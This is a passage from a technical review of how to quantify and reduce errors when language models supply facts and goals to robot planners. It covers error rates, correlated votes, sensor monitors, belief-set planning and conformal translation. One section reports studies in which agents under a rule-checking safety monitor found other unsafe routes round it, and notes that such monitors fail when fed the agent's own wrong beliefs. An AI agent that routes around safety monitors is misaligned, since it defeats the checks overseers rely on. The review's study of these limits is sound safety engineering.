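Cleaveland and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator with a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle. They computed the ranges from 181,000 detector readings. In 500 further runs, the car approached at 20 metres per second from 50 metres away and crashed 330 times. The full method's range always contained the true probability of safety, as far as those runs could determine it, while the range from a method that used the plain estimates never did. The guarantee assumes that the fitted curve captures how much detection varies within each bin, which they say was largely true in their tests. Wide bins gave very wide ranges. The statistics work for any component with a fixed, finite set of outputs, including a language model that answers yes or no.

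A confusion matrix can also help an engineer choose a controller. In DeepDECS, a model checker uses the measured error rates to compare possible controllers and select the best. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (Fan and Lin, 2025) shows that the chosen controller can become less safe when those rates go out of date. The paper's robot moves or waits depending on whether a network predicts a collision. With the original matrix, the safest controller that met the time limit had a 93.51% probability of avoiding a collision. After the surroundings changed, the network missed 92% of collisions, and the same controller's probability of avoiding one fell to 78.78%.

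Fan and Lin's system monitored its recent accuracy. When accuracy fell below 90%, it retrained the network, measured a new matrix and selected a new controller. In one simulation, average safety was 90.5% with these updates and 78.6% without them. Random guessing achieved 81.2%, better than using the outdated network.

Users of a hosted language model usually can't retrain it, but they can still measure its accuracy again and choose a more cautious controller. Measuring accuracy requires correct answers to compare with, and a robot gets these more readily for some mistakes than for others. If it wrongly decides that a shelf is clear, it may find out by hitting a bowl, but if it wrongly decides that a clear shelf is full, it may never find out.

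### Applying error rates to language models

Older methods for learned perception suit a language model best when it answers a fixed set of yes-or-no questions, because they then need only a small table of errors for each predicate.

The taxiing model draws a new error at every step, which is plausible because the aircraft moves between images. But a language model with its randomness turned off, as in ViPlan, should give the same answer whenever it is asked the same question about the same photograph. A chain that draws new errors would then predict that the robot soon recovers from a mistake, when it may remain stuck. An engineer can include the previous answer in the chain's state, but must then measure how often answers change as well as how often they are wrong.

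Goals and rules have no equivalent table. The table for a shelf needs only two rows, clear and not clear, but nobody can list all the meanings a request might have. An overall rate of wrong goals would not be enough, because the risk depends on which wrong goal the model writes.

Researchers have built Markov chains for language models, but for other purposes:

- *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) deals with direct planning. A program asks the model for an action in every state that the model's own choices can reach, then gives the resulting chain to the model checker Storm. The model has to act without memory and always give the same answer in the same state, and the states come from a formal description of the environment. The check therefore doesn't cover misread photographs.
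- *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) builds a chain from the probabilities that a model assigns to each next piece of text. It leaves out unlikely continuations and calculates a limit on the error this causes. The chain describes what the model is likely to write, whether or not it is true.
- *ProbGuard* (2025) learns a chain from records of an agent's behaviour and uses it to predict unsafe states during operation. Experts first choose the predicates that describe a state, so the predictions depend on those predicates having the right values.

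None of these chains compares the facts a model reports with the true facts. No one appears to have published a study like the taxiway one for a language model that supplies a planner's facts, although the method would allow it.

### A hundred placements

The arithmetic for the kitchen is short. Suppose that on each errand the robot checks one shelf and puts the milk there if the answer is "clear". The shelf is occupied 20% of the time, and the language model calls an occupied shelf clear 5% of the time. The probability of a collision on one errand is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. Over 100 errands, the probability of at least one collision is

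1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

One remedy is to require three reports of "clear". If their errors are independent, all three are wrong about an occupied shelf with probability 0.05³ = 0.000125, and the risk over 100 errands falls from 63% to about 0.25%. If the three reports are always wrong together, the risk stays at 63%.

Most real cases will fall somewhere in between. Suppose that certain occupied shelves, such as those with a glass bowl, mislead all three reports, while the remaining errors are independent:

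| Proportion of each report's errors that all three share | Risk of at least one collision in 100 errands |
|---|---|
| None | 0.25% |
| One-fifth | 18% |
| Half | 39% |
| All | 63% |

Even when only a small proportion of errors are shared, they account for nearly all the remaining risk. Tripling the number of reports therefore helps much less than it seems to, unless an engineer has checked how often the reports are wrong at the same time.

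The 0.0125% chance of three wrong reports is also far too low for an ordinary test to confirm. Demonstrating it directly at 95% confidence would take about 24,000 photographs of occupied shelves with no joint errors. Multiplying the three 5% error rates together avoids that testing, but only by assuming that the errors are independent. Small tests reveal little even about one report. If a model makes no mistakes on 100 photographs of occupied shelves, its error rate could still be as high as 3.6%, using the kind of interval that Cleaveland and colleagues use. At that rate, the risk over 100 errands would be 52%.

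The rule for combining the reports matters too. If a robot asks again whenever the model reports "occupied" and acts on the first "clear", ten attempts at an occupied shelf would raise the probability of a false "clear" from 5% to 40%, assuming independent errors. Requiring three reports of "clear" would make that mistake less likely, but if the model also calls clear shelves occupied 5% of the time, the robot would refuse about 14% of the clear shelves it checks.

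### How independent are the answers?

The easiest way to get three reports is to ask one model three times. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that repeated samples can be nearly independent, and cites a result in which voting among samples raised accuracy on school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points.

Mathematics is a favourable case, however. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that when wrong answers are scattered over many values, the right answer can win a vote even if most samples are wrong. The question "Is the shelf clear?" has only one wrong answer, so the wrong votes all go to it. The same paper gives a formula for how many independent votes *N* correlated ones are worth:

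*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between any two votes. If ρ is 0.5, three votes are worth 1.5 independent votes, and no number of votes is worth more than two.

Using several models helps less than one might expect. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

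*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models share more errors when they come from the same developer, use the same base architecture, or are individually more accurate. Better models would therefore make fewer mistakes, but a larger proportion might be common to all of them.

Choosing models for their differences helps somewhat. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups chosen this way gave fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable groups on all ten benchmarks. The largest reduction was 4.3 wrong answers per 100 questions, and the reduction on school mathematics was 0.2.

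These studies measured majority votes, mostly on text, while the kitchen rule requires all three reports to agree. They give good reason to doubt that the reports' errors are independent, but they don't measure how correlated those errors are for photographs of shelves. An engineer can measure that directly by counting how often all three reports are wrong about the same photograph.

### Monitors and other sensors

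A different kind of sensor is likely to provide more independent evidence than another language model. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, developed a way to use such evidence in self-driving cars. Their monitor tests the outputs of the perception modules, for example by checking whether the camera and the laser scanner detect the same obstacles. When some tests fail, one version looks for the smallest set of faults that would explain the results.

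A monitor can identify more faults when the system has more redundancy. If a camera and one other sensor give conflicting readings of a shelf, at least one is wrong, but the monitor can't identify which. The conflict is still enough reason for a robot holding a carton of milk to stop. In realistic driving-simulator scenarios, the monitors gave enough warning to stop the car before an accident, and they typically ran in under five milliseconds.

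Antonante and colleagues test only the modules' outputs, so one of the modules could be a language model that reports facts. The sensors must still fail in different ways. If a camera misses a glass bowl, a laser scanner might miss it too, because light passes through glass, but a scale under the shelf would register the bowl's weight. No sensor measures what a user meant by a request, so the best independent source for goals is usually the user.

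Monitors for language-model agents more often check each action against a set of rules. Dantas and colleagues consider this the most mature way to enforce safety, and cite a study of household agents in which it reduced unsafe actions by 65.37%. Its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. In another study they cite, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions by agents that carry out transactions with software tools, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly because they found other unsafe routes.

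This kind of monitor also needs facts to apply its rules to. If it enforces "never place anything on a shelf that isn't clear" using the agent's own beliefs, and the agent wrongly believes the shelf is clear, the monitor will approve the step that breaks the bowl.

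## Can a planner allow for several readings of the scene or the instruction?

A PDDL problem file can't record uncertainty, so the planner treats a fact the model was only 60% sure of the same as one it was certain about. The alternative is to keep several versions of the scene and look for a plan that works in all of them. Azran and colleagues built such a system for household robots. *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pretrained Perception* (Azran and Keren, 2026) then studied how to choose which versions to keep.

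A belief set contains the versions that the planner treats as possible, and a conformant plan reaches the goal from every one of them.

### The milk and two doubtful shelves

Azran and Keren illustrate the method with a carton of milk and two shelves, so it fits the kitchen robot directly:

1. The system asks the model a yes-or-no question about each possible fact. It reads the probabilities that the model assigns to "yes" and "no" as its next word, and divides the first by the sum of the two. Suppose this gives 0.6 for clear(top-shelf) and 0.95 for clear(bottom-shelf). If the model's likeliest answer is "unknown", and nothing else is known about the fact, its probability is 0.5.
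2. The system multiplies these probabilities to get one for each complete state.
3. It removes states that break an exclusion rule, such as the milk being in two places, and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1.
4. It adds states to the belief set, starting with the most likely, until their total probability reaches a threshold θ that the user has chosen.
5. A conformant planner searches for a plan that works from every state in the set.

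| Top shelf | Bottom shelf | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Clear | 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Not clear | Clear | 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38 | 0.95 |
| Clear | Not clear | 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 | 0.98 |
| Not clear | Not clear | 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 | 1.00 |

With θ = 0.9, the belief set contains the first two states. The bottom shelf is clear in both, so the planner returns `(place milk bottom-shelf)`. If the planner had only the most likely state, in which two shelves are clear, it might choose the top one, which has a 40% chance of being occupied.

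Raising the threshold can leave the robot without a plan. With θ = 0.97, the set also includes the third state, where only the top shelf is clear. No shelf is clear in all three states, so there is no conformant plan. Azran and colleagues' system then looks for the highest threshold at which a plan exists. Here that is 0.95, so the robot would go ahead with less confidence than the user had asked for. In their planning tests, Azran and Keren drop the fixed threshold, use the largest set that has a plan, and report its total probability as the confidence in that plan.

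The domain file also affects which conformant plans exist. In one household task, a radio behind the robot's gripper made it look as if the robot was already holding a book. The conformant plan was to put the book on the shelf, then go to the book, pick it up and put it on the shelf. This plan works whether or not the robot is holding the book at the start, because the domain file lets the robot attempt to put down something it isn't holding, with no effect. The `place` action in the kitchen domain requires holding(milk), so a planner could not use the same approach there.

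### Ruling out impossible states

Exclusion rules change the probabilities as well as the list of states. Suppose the model gives 0.9 for holding(milk) and 0.3 for on(milk, top-shelf). Multiplying these gives a probability of 0.27 to the state where both are true, but the milk can't be in both places. Removing that state leaves a total of 0.73, and the other states' probabilities are divided by that total. The probability that the robot is holding the milk and the milk is not on the shelf therefore rises from 0.63 to 0.63 / 0.73 ≈ 0.86.

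The rules come from Fast Downward, a widely used classical planner. Azran and Keren give it an artificial but sensible starting state, such as every grocery item on one table and the gripper empty, because a wrong one could make it miss some rules. In ALFWorld, Fast Downward found no useful rules, so they wrote a few by hand.

A large scene has far too many possible states to list. The search algorithm, PRaVaSS, starts from the most likely state and changes one fact at a time, always continuing from the most likely state it has not yet processed. It skips impossible states but still checks their neighbours. Azran and Keren proved that this finds the smallest set of states that reaches the threshold θ. PRaVaSS is still exponential in the worst case, but within ten seconds it could handle up to 34 facts with θ = 0.99 and 61 with θ = 0.5, while listing every state worked for at most 24.

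### When does the set contain the true state?

A conformant plan works from the true state if the belief set contains that state and the domain file is correct. Azran and colleagues proved that the set contains the true state if the errors on all the facts add up to less than θ. The error on a fact is the absolute difference between its probability and its truth value, which is 1 if the fact is true and 0 if it is false.

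The proof is short. If the errors are ε₁ … εₙ, the true state has a probability of at least

(1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂) … (1 − εₙ) ≥ 1 − (ε₁ + … + εₙ)

When the sum is below θ, this probability is above 1 − θ. The states outside the set have a total probability of at most 1 − θ, so the true state can't be one of them.

The method protects against errors the model is unsure about, but not against confident ones. Suppose a bowl is on the top shelf and the bottom shelf is clear. With the probabilities above, the errors are 0.6 and 0.05, which add up to 0.65. This is below 0.9, so the theorem applies. But if the model had given 0.97 for clear(top-shelf), the errors would add up to 1.02. The state with two clear shelves would then have a probability of about 0.92, enough to fill the set by itself, and the robot might break the bowl.

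The condition is also hard to meet in a large scene. A Blocksworld scene with ten blocks has 120 possible facts. If the error on each is only 0.01, the sum is 1.2, which is above any possible threshold, and the theorem guarantees nothing. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, and in this example the true state is still the most likely one, with a probability of about 0.3, and is the first to enter the set.

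The set's size is a more practical difficulty in that scene. Without exclusion rules, the set would need about 71,000 states to reach θ = 0.9, and the planner would have to find one plan that works from all of them.

Looking again can reduce the errors. Azran and colleagues' system takes a new image after each action and combines the new probabilities with the old ones by multiplying the odds. Two readings of 0.6 combine to give 0.69, and ten give 0.98. They prove that the true state eventually enters the set if the scene stays the same and the model favours the right answer by some minimum margin in every image where the fact is visible. Their formula requires 25 images for 120 facts, with θ = 0.9 and probabilities of at least 0.6 for the right answers, if each fact is visible in half of the images.

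That assumption excludes the case of the glass bowl. If the model assigns 0.6 to "clear" for every observation of the occupied shelf, multiplying the odds from ten observations as if they were independent evidence will give a 98% probability that the shelf is clear.

### Results in simulated homes

Azran and colleagues tested their system with GPT-4.1 on household tasks from ViPlan, but withheld the information about hidden objects that the original benchmark supplies. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

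| Tasks | Direct planning | One state | Belief set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 20 | 40 | 87 |
| Medium | 7 | 21 | 57 |
| Hard | 33 | 0 | 67 |

In one task, the robot had to take a bowl to the sink, but the bowl was inside a closed cabinet. When GPT-4.1 planned directly, its plan depended on the robot being able to reach the bowl. The conformant plan had to work for every state in the belief set, including those with the bowl in the cabinet, so it opened the cabinet first.

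These differences are large, but the percentages are consistent with samples of only 15 simple, 14 medium and 9 hard tasks. Azran and colleagues also excluded the types of task on which the conformant planner hung without returning a plan or reporting failure. They excluded these for all three methods, whatever the outcome, but a hang should count as a failure because it leaves the robot without a plan.

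It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the belief set. The first plan was valid equally often with one state and with a belief set, 50% of the time on medium tasks and 22% on hard ones. The advantage on these tasks must have come later, when the belief-set system could also use its memory of earlier images and had stricter rules for replanning. It called the planner at most about twice per task, while the one-state system called it ten times on hard tasks.

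Azran and Keren isolated the effect of the belief set better by giving each method one image and one chance to plan. They used 1,200 Blocksworld problems and 600 problems about moving groceries between tables. The results table gives the percentage of plans that reached the goal. The GPT-4.1 figures come from the main experiment and the others from a later run.

| Model | Blocksworld, one state | Blocksworld, belief set | Groceries, one state | Groceries, belief set |
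|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 16.7 | 32.6 | 70.7 | 80.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 35.0 | 84.1 | 66.2 | 80.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 18.3 | 37.8 | 31.0 | 68.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 22.3 | 55.4 | 33.7 | 65.3 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 17.6 | 32.2 | 11.5 | 10.3 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 24.8 | 42.8 | 10.2 | 10.2 |

The belief set helped all six models in Blocksworld and four of them with groceries. The two smallest Gemma models gave such vague probabilities for the groceries that no method scored much above 10%.

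GPT-4.1's 16.7% score in Blocksworld when planning from its most likely state is puzzling. Elsewhere in the study, its most likely state was exactly right in 79% of the Blocksworld scenes, and a planner given the true state solved every problem, so the score should have been at least 79%. The open-weight models are better evidence for the method in Blocksworld, because their one-state scores roughly match how often their most likely state was right.

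The improvement required both exclusion rules and belief sets. In Blocksworld, GPT-4.1's belief sets did no better than a single state with a weaker set of rules. Choosing only the most likely state that obeyed the rules still missed the true state much more often than using a belief set did.

In a separate test on 115 ALFWorld tasks with hidden facts, the method solved 93.0% before seeing any of those facts, compared with 72.2% for planning from a single state. It was slow, taking over two and a half minutes on average to plan. When the researchers revealed one hidden fact, the scores rose to 96.5% and 80.0%. This test gave every hidden fact a probability of 0.5 instead of using the model's own estimates.

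### A 90% set that is right 78% of the time

The threshold refers to the probability that the system assigns to the set, not to how often the set contains the true state. Azran and Keren call that frequency coverage, and they measured it. The table gives GPT-4.1's results with θ = 0.9.

| Domain | Most likely state is true | Probability assigned to the set | Coverage | Average number of states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
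| Blocksworld | 79% | 96% | 93% | 4 |
| Groceries | 28% | 91% | 78% | 27 |
| ALFWorld | 52% | 91% | 86% | 1,039 |

All three belief sets contained the true state much more often than a single guess matched it, but each did so less often than its assigned probability implied. In the later run, GPT-4.1's largest gap at thresholds between 0.9 and 0.99 was 11 percentage points. The gap was much wider for some open-weight models. Gemma 4 E2B's sets in Blocksworld were assigned a probability of at least 90% but contained the true state only 44% of the time.

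Azran and Keren obtained these results after correcting the model's raw probabilities. They compared those probabilities with the right answers on labelled images from each domain, then fitted a curve to adjust them. The measured coverage therefore applies only to the corrected probabilities. An engineer would need labelled images of the kitchen to make the same correction, much as for a confusion matrix.

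Part of the gap may come from treating errors as independent, since one patch of glare can cause a model to misjudge several facts at once. Azran and Keren simulated a disturbance that corrupted related facts together. The probability assigned to a set was never more than 4.4 percentage points above the correct figure, and coverage stayed between 84% and 98%, but the sets were up to 4.6 times the size they needed to be.

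That result is reassuring about independence, but the simulation gave the system the correct probability for each separate fact, already adjusted for the disturbance. A real model might not become less confident in glare, and the test doesn't measure the effect of that.

The method also needs the model's probabilities for its next word. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read them, but the provider of a hosted model decides whether to return them. OpenAI's interface returned them for GPT-4.1, the only closed model in either study, so the results don't establish that the method would work with the leading closed models of late 2026. If the probabilities are unavailable, a system can ask the same question several times and count how often it gets each answer, though this takes many more calls.

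A belief set also cannot make up for an object missing from the list, a wrong rule in the domain file, or a goal that the model has translated incorrectly.

### Translating instructions at a chosen success rate

*ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to goals. It translates instructions into temporal logic and lets the user choose how often the translation should be right. It builds each formula one piece at a time, querying GPT-4o ten times for each piece. A piece can be an operator such as □, a proposition such as "the robot is at box 1", or a marker that ends the formula. The system uses the share of the ten answers that agree on a piece as the model's confidence in it, so it doesn't need word probabilities.

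These shares are not reliable probabilities, so the system uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a cut-off from examples with known answers:

1. An engineer collects instructions and their correct formulas. The experiments used 200.
2. GPT-4o and a second model, DeepSeek-V3, each answer every step ten times. For each instruction, the system records the lowest share that the right piece received from either model at any step.
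3. The system sets the cut-off so that enough of the 200 recorded shares reach it. For a 95% success rate the number is 191, and for 99% it is 199.
4. For a new instruction, the system keeps every piece whose share reaches the cut-off.

If only one piece remains, the system adds it to the formula. If several remain, it queries DeepSeek-V3 and keeps the pieces that pass for both models. If more than one is still left, the user chooses. If none is right, the user can stop the translation, which counts as a failure.

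Suppose the instruction is "Put the milk away but leave the top shelf free", and the formula already says that the milk will end up on a shelf. Seven of GPT-4o's ten answers end the formula there, dropping the condition about the top shelf, and three continue it with "and". Both options pass a cut-off of 0.2. If nine of DeepSeek-V3's ten answers are "and", only that option passes for both models, and the translation continues with it. If both options pass for DeepSeek-V3 too, the system asks the user.

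Very high success rates may be out of reach. If the right piece never appears among the answers for two of the 200 examples, the cut-off for a 99% success rate falls to zero, and the system can't rule anything out.

### Instructions of a new kind

The guarantee holds if future instructions come from the same distribution as the examples and the user picks the right piece whenever the system offers it. Sundarsingh and colleagues tested the system on the delivery tasks it was calibrated for, and then on other kinds of task, such as relaying messages, greeting people and exploring. "User asked" is the percentage of instructions for which the system needed the user's help at least once.

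| Chosen success rate (%) | Delivery tasks, correct (%) | Delivery tasks, user asked (%) | New kinds of task, correct (%) | New kinds of task, user asked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 94.4 | 0 | 79.5 | 3.5 |
| 97 | 96.8 | 2.5 | 80.5 | 4 |
| 99 | 99.2 | 4 | 84.5 | 6 |

On familiar tasks, the system came close to each chosen rate and rarely asked for help. Without the second model, it needed the user's help with 30% to 36.5% of the instructions. In a separate comparison, always taking GPT-4o's most frequent answer gave 87.4%.

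On new kinds of task, about one translation in five was wrong at the 95% setting, yet the system asked the user about only 3.5% of the instructions. In most of the failures, one or both models produced a set that lacked the right piece. Engineers therefore can learn little from the number of questions about whether users have started to ask for unfamiliar things. An engineer building a household robot would need examples from the people who will use it, and new ones when their requests change.

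Even for familiar instructions, the success rate is an average. A 95% rate could mean that the system is nearly always right about simple requests and often wrong about complicated ones. Its most common mistake was a misplaced bracket. For "Go to monument 3, take a picture and stay there", GPT-4o wrote

◇(monument_3 ∧ photo) ∧ □monument_3

which requires the robot to be at the monument from the very beginning. The correct formula, ◇(monument_3 ∧ photo ∧ □monument_3), requires it to stay only once it has taken the picture.

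Whether a translation counts as correct also depends on how the person who wrote the example formulas read the instruction. One delivery instruction was to avoid a region until reaching a certain street "while delivering" something, which left it unclear whether the delivery could start before the robot reached the street. Sundarsingh and colleagues counted the reading they had intended as correct and the other as an error. They acknowledge that the system may do worse if its users read such phrases differently.

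### When should the robot ask?

Questions help only if the user can answer them, so a household system would have to present the options in English, such as "Should the top shelf stay free?" The experiments measured how often the system asked for help but did not test whether ordinary users would answer correctly.

Too many questions would also make a robot tiresome to use. In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) reduced the number of questions asked by a small language model that plans directly. They trained it to leave fewer options open when the right action is among them, and the share of steps on which it asked for help fell from 12.7% to 9.7%.

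When the scene is uncertain, a conformant planner can help decide whether the robot needs to ask a question. With θ = 0.9, the robot doesn't need to ask about the top shelf, because the bottom one is clear in both states. With θ = 0.97, there is no plan, but one question about the bottom shelf could resolve the uncertainty.

The same reasoning applies to an ambiguous instruction. If "a clear shelf" could mean a completely empty shelf or one with room for a carton, a plan that uses an empty shelf satisfies both readings. If the only space left is on a half-full shelf, no plan satisfies both, and the robot has to ask which one is meant.
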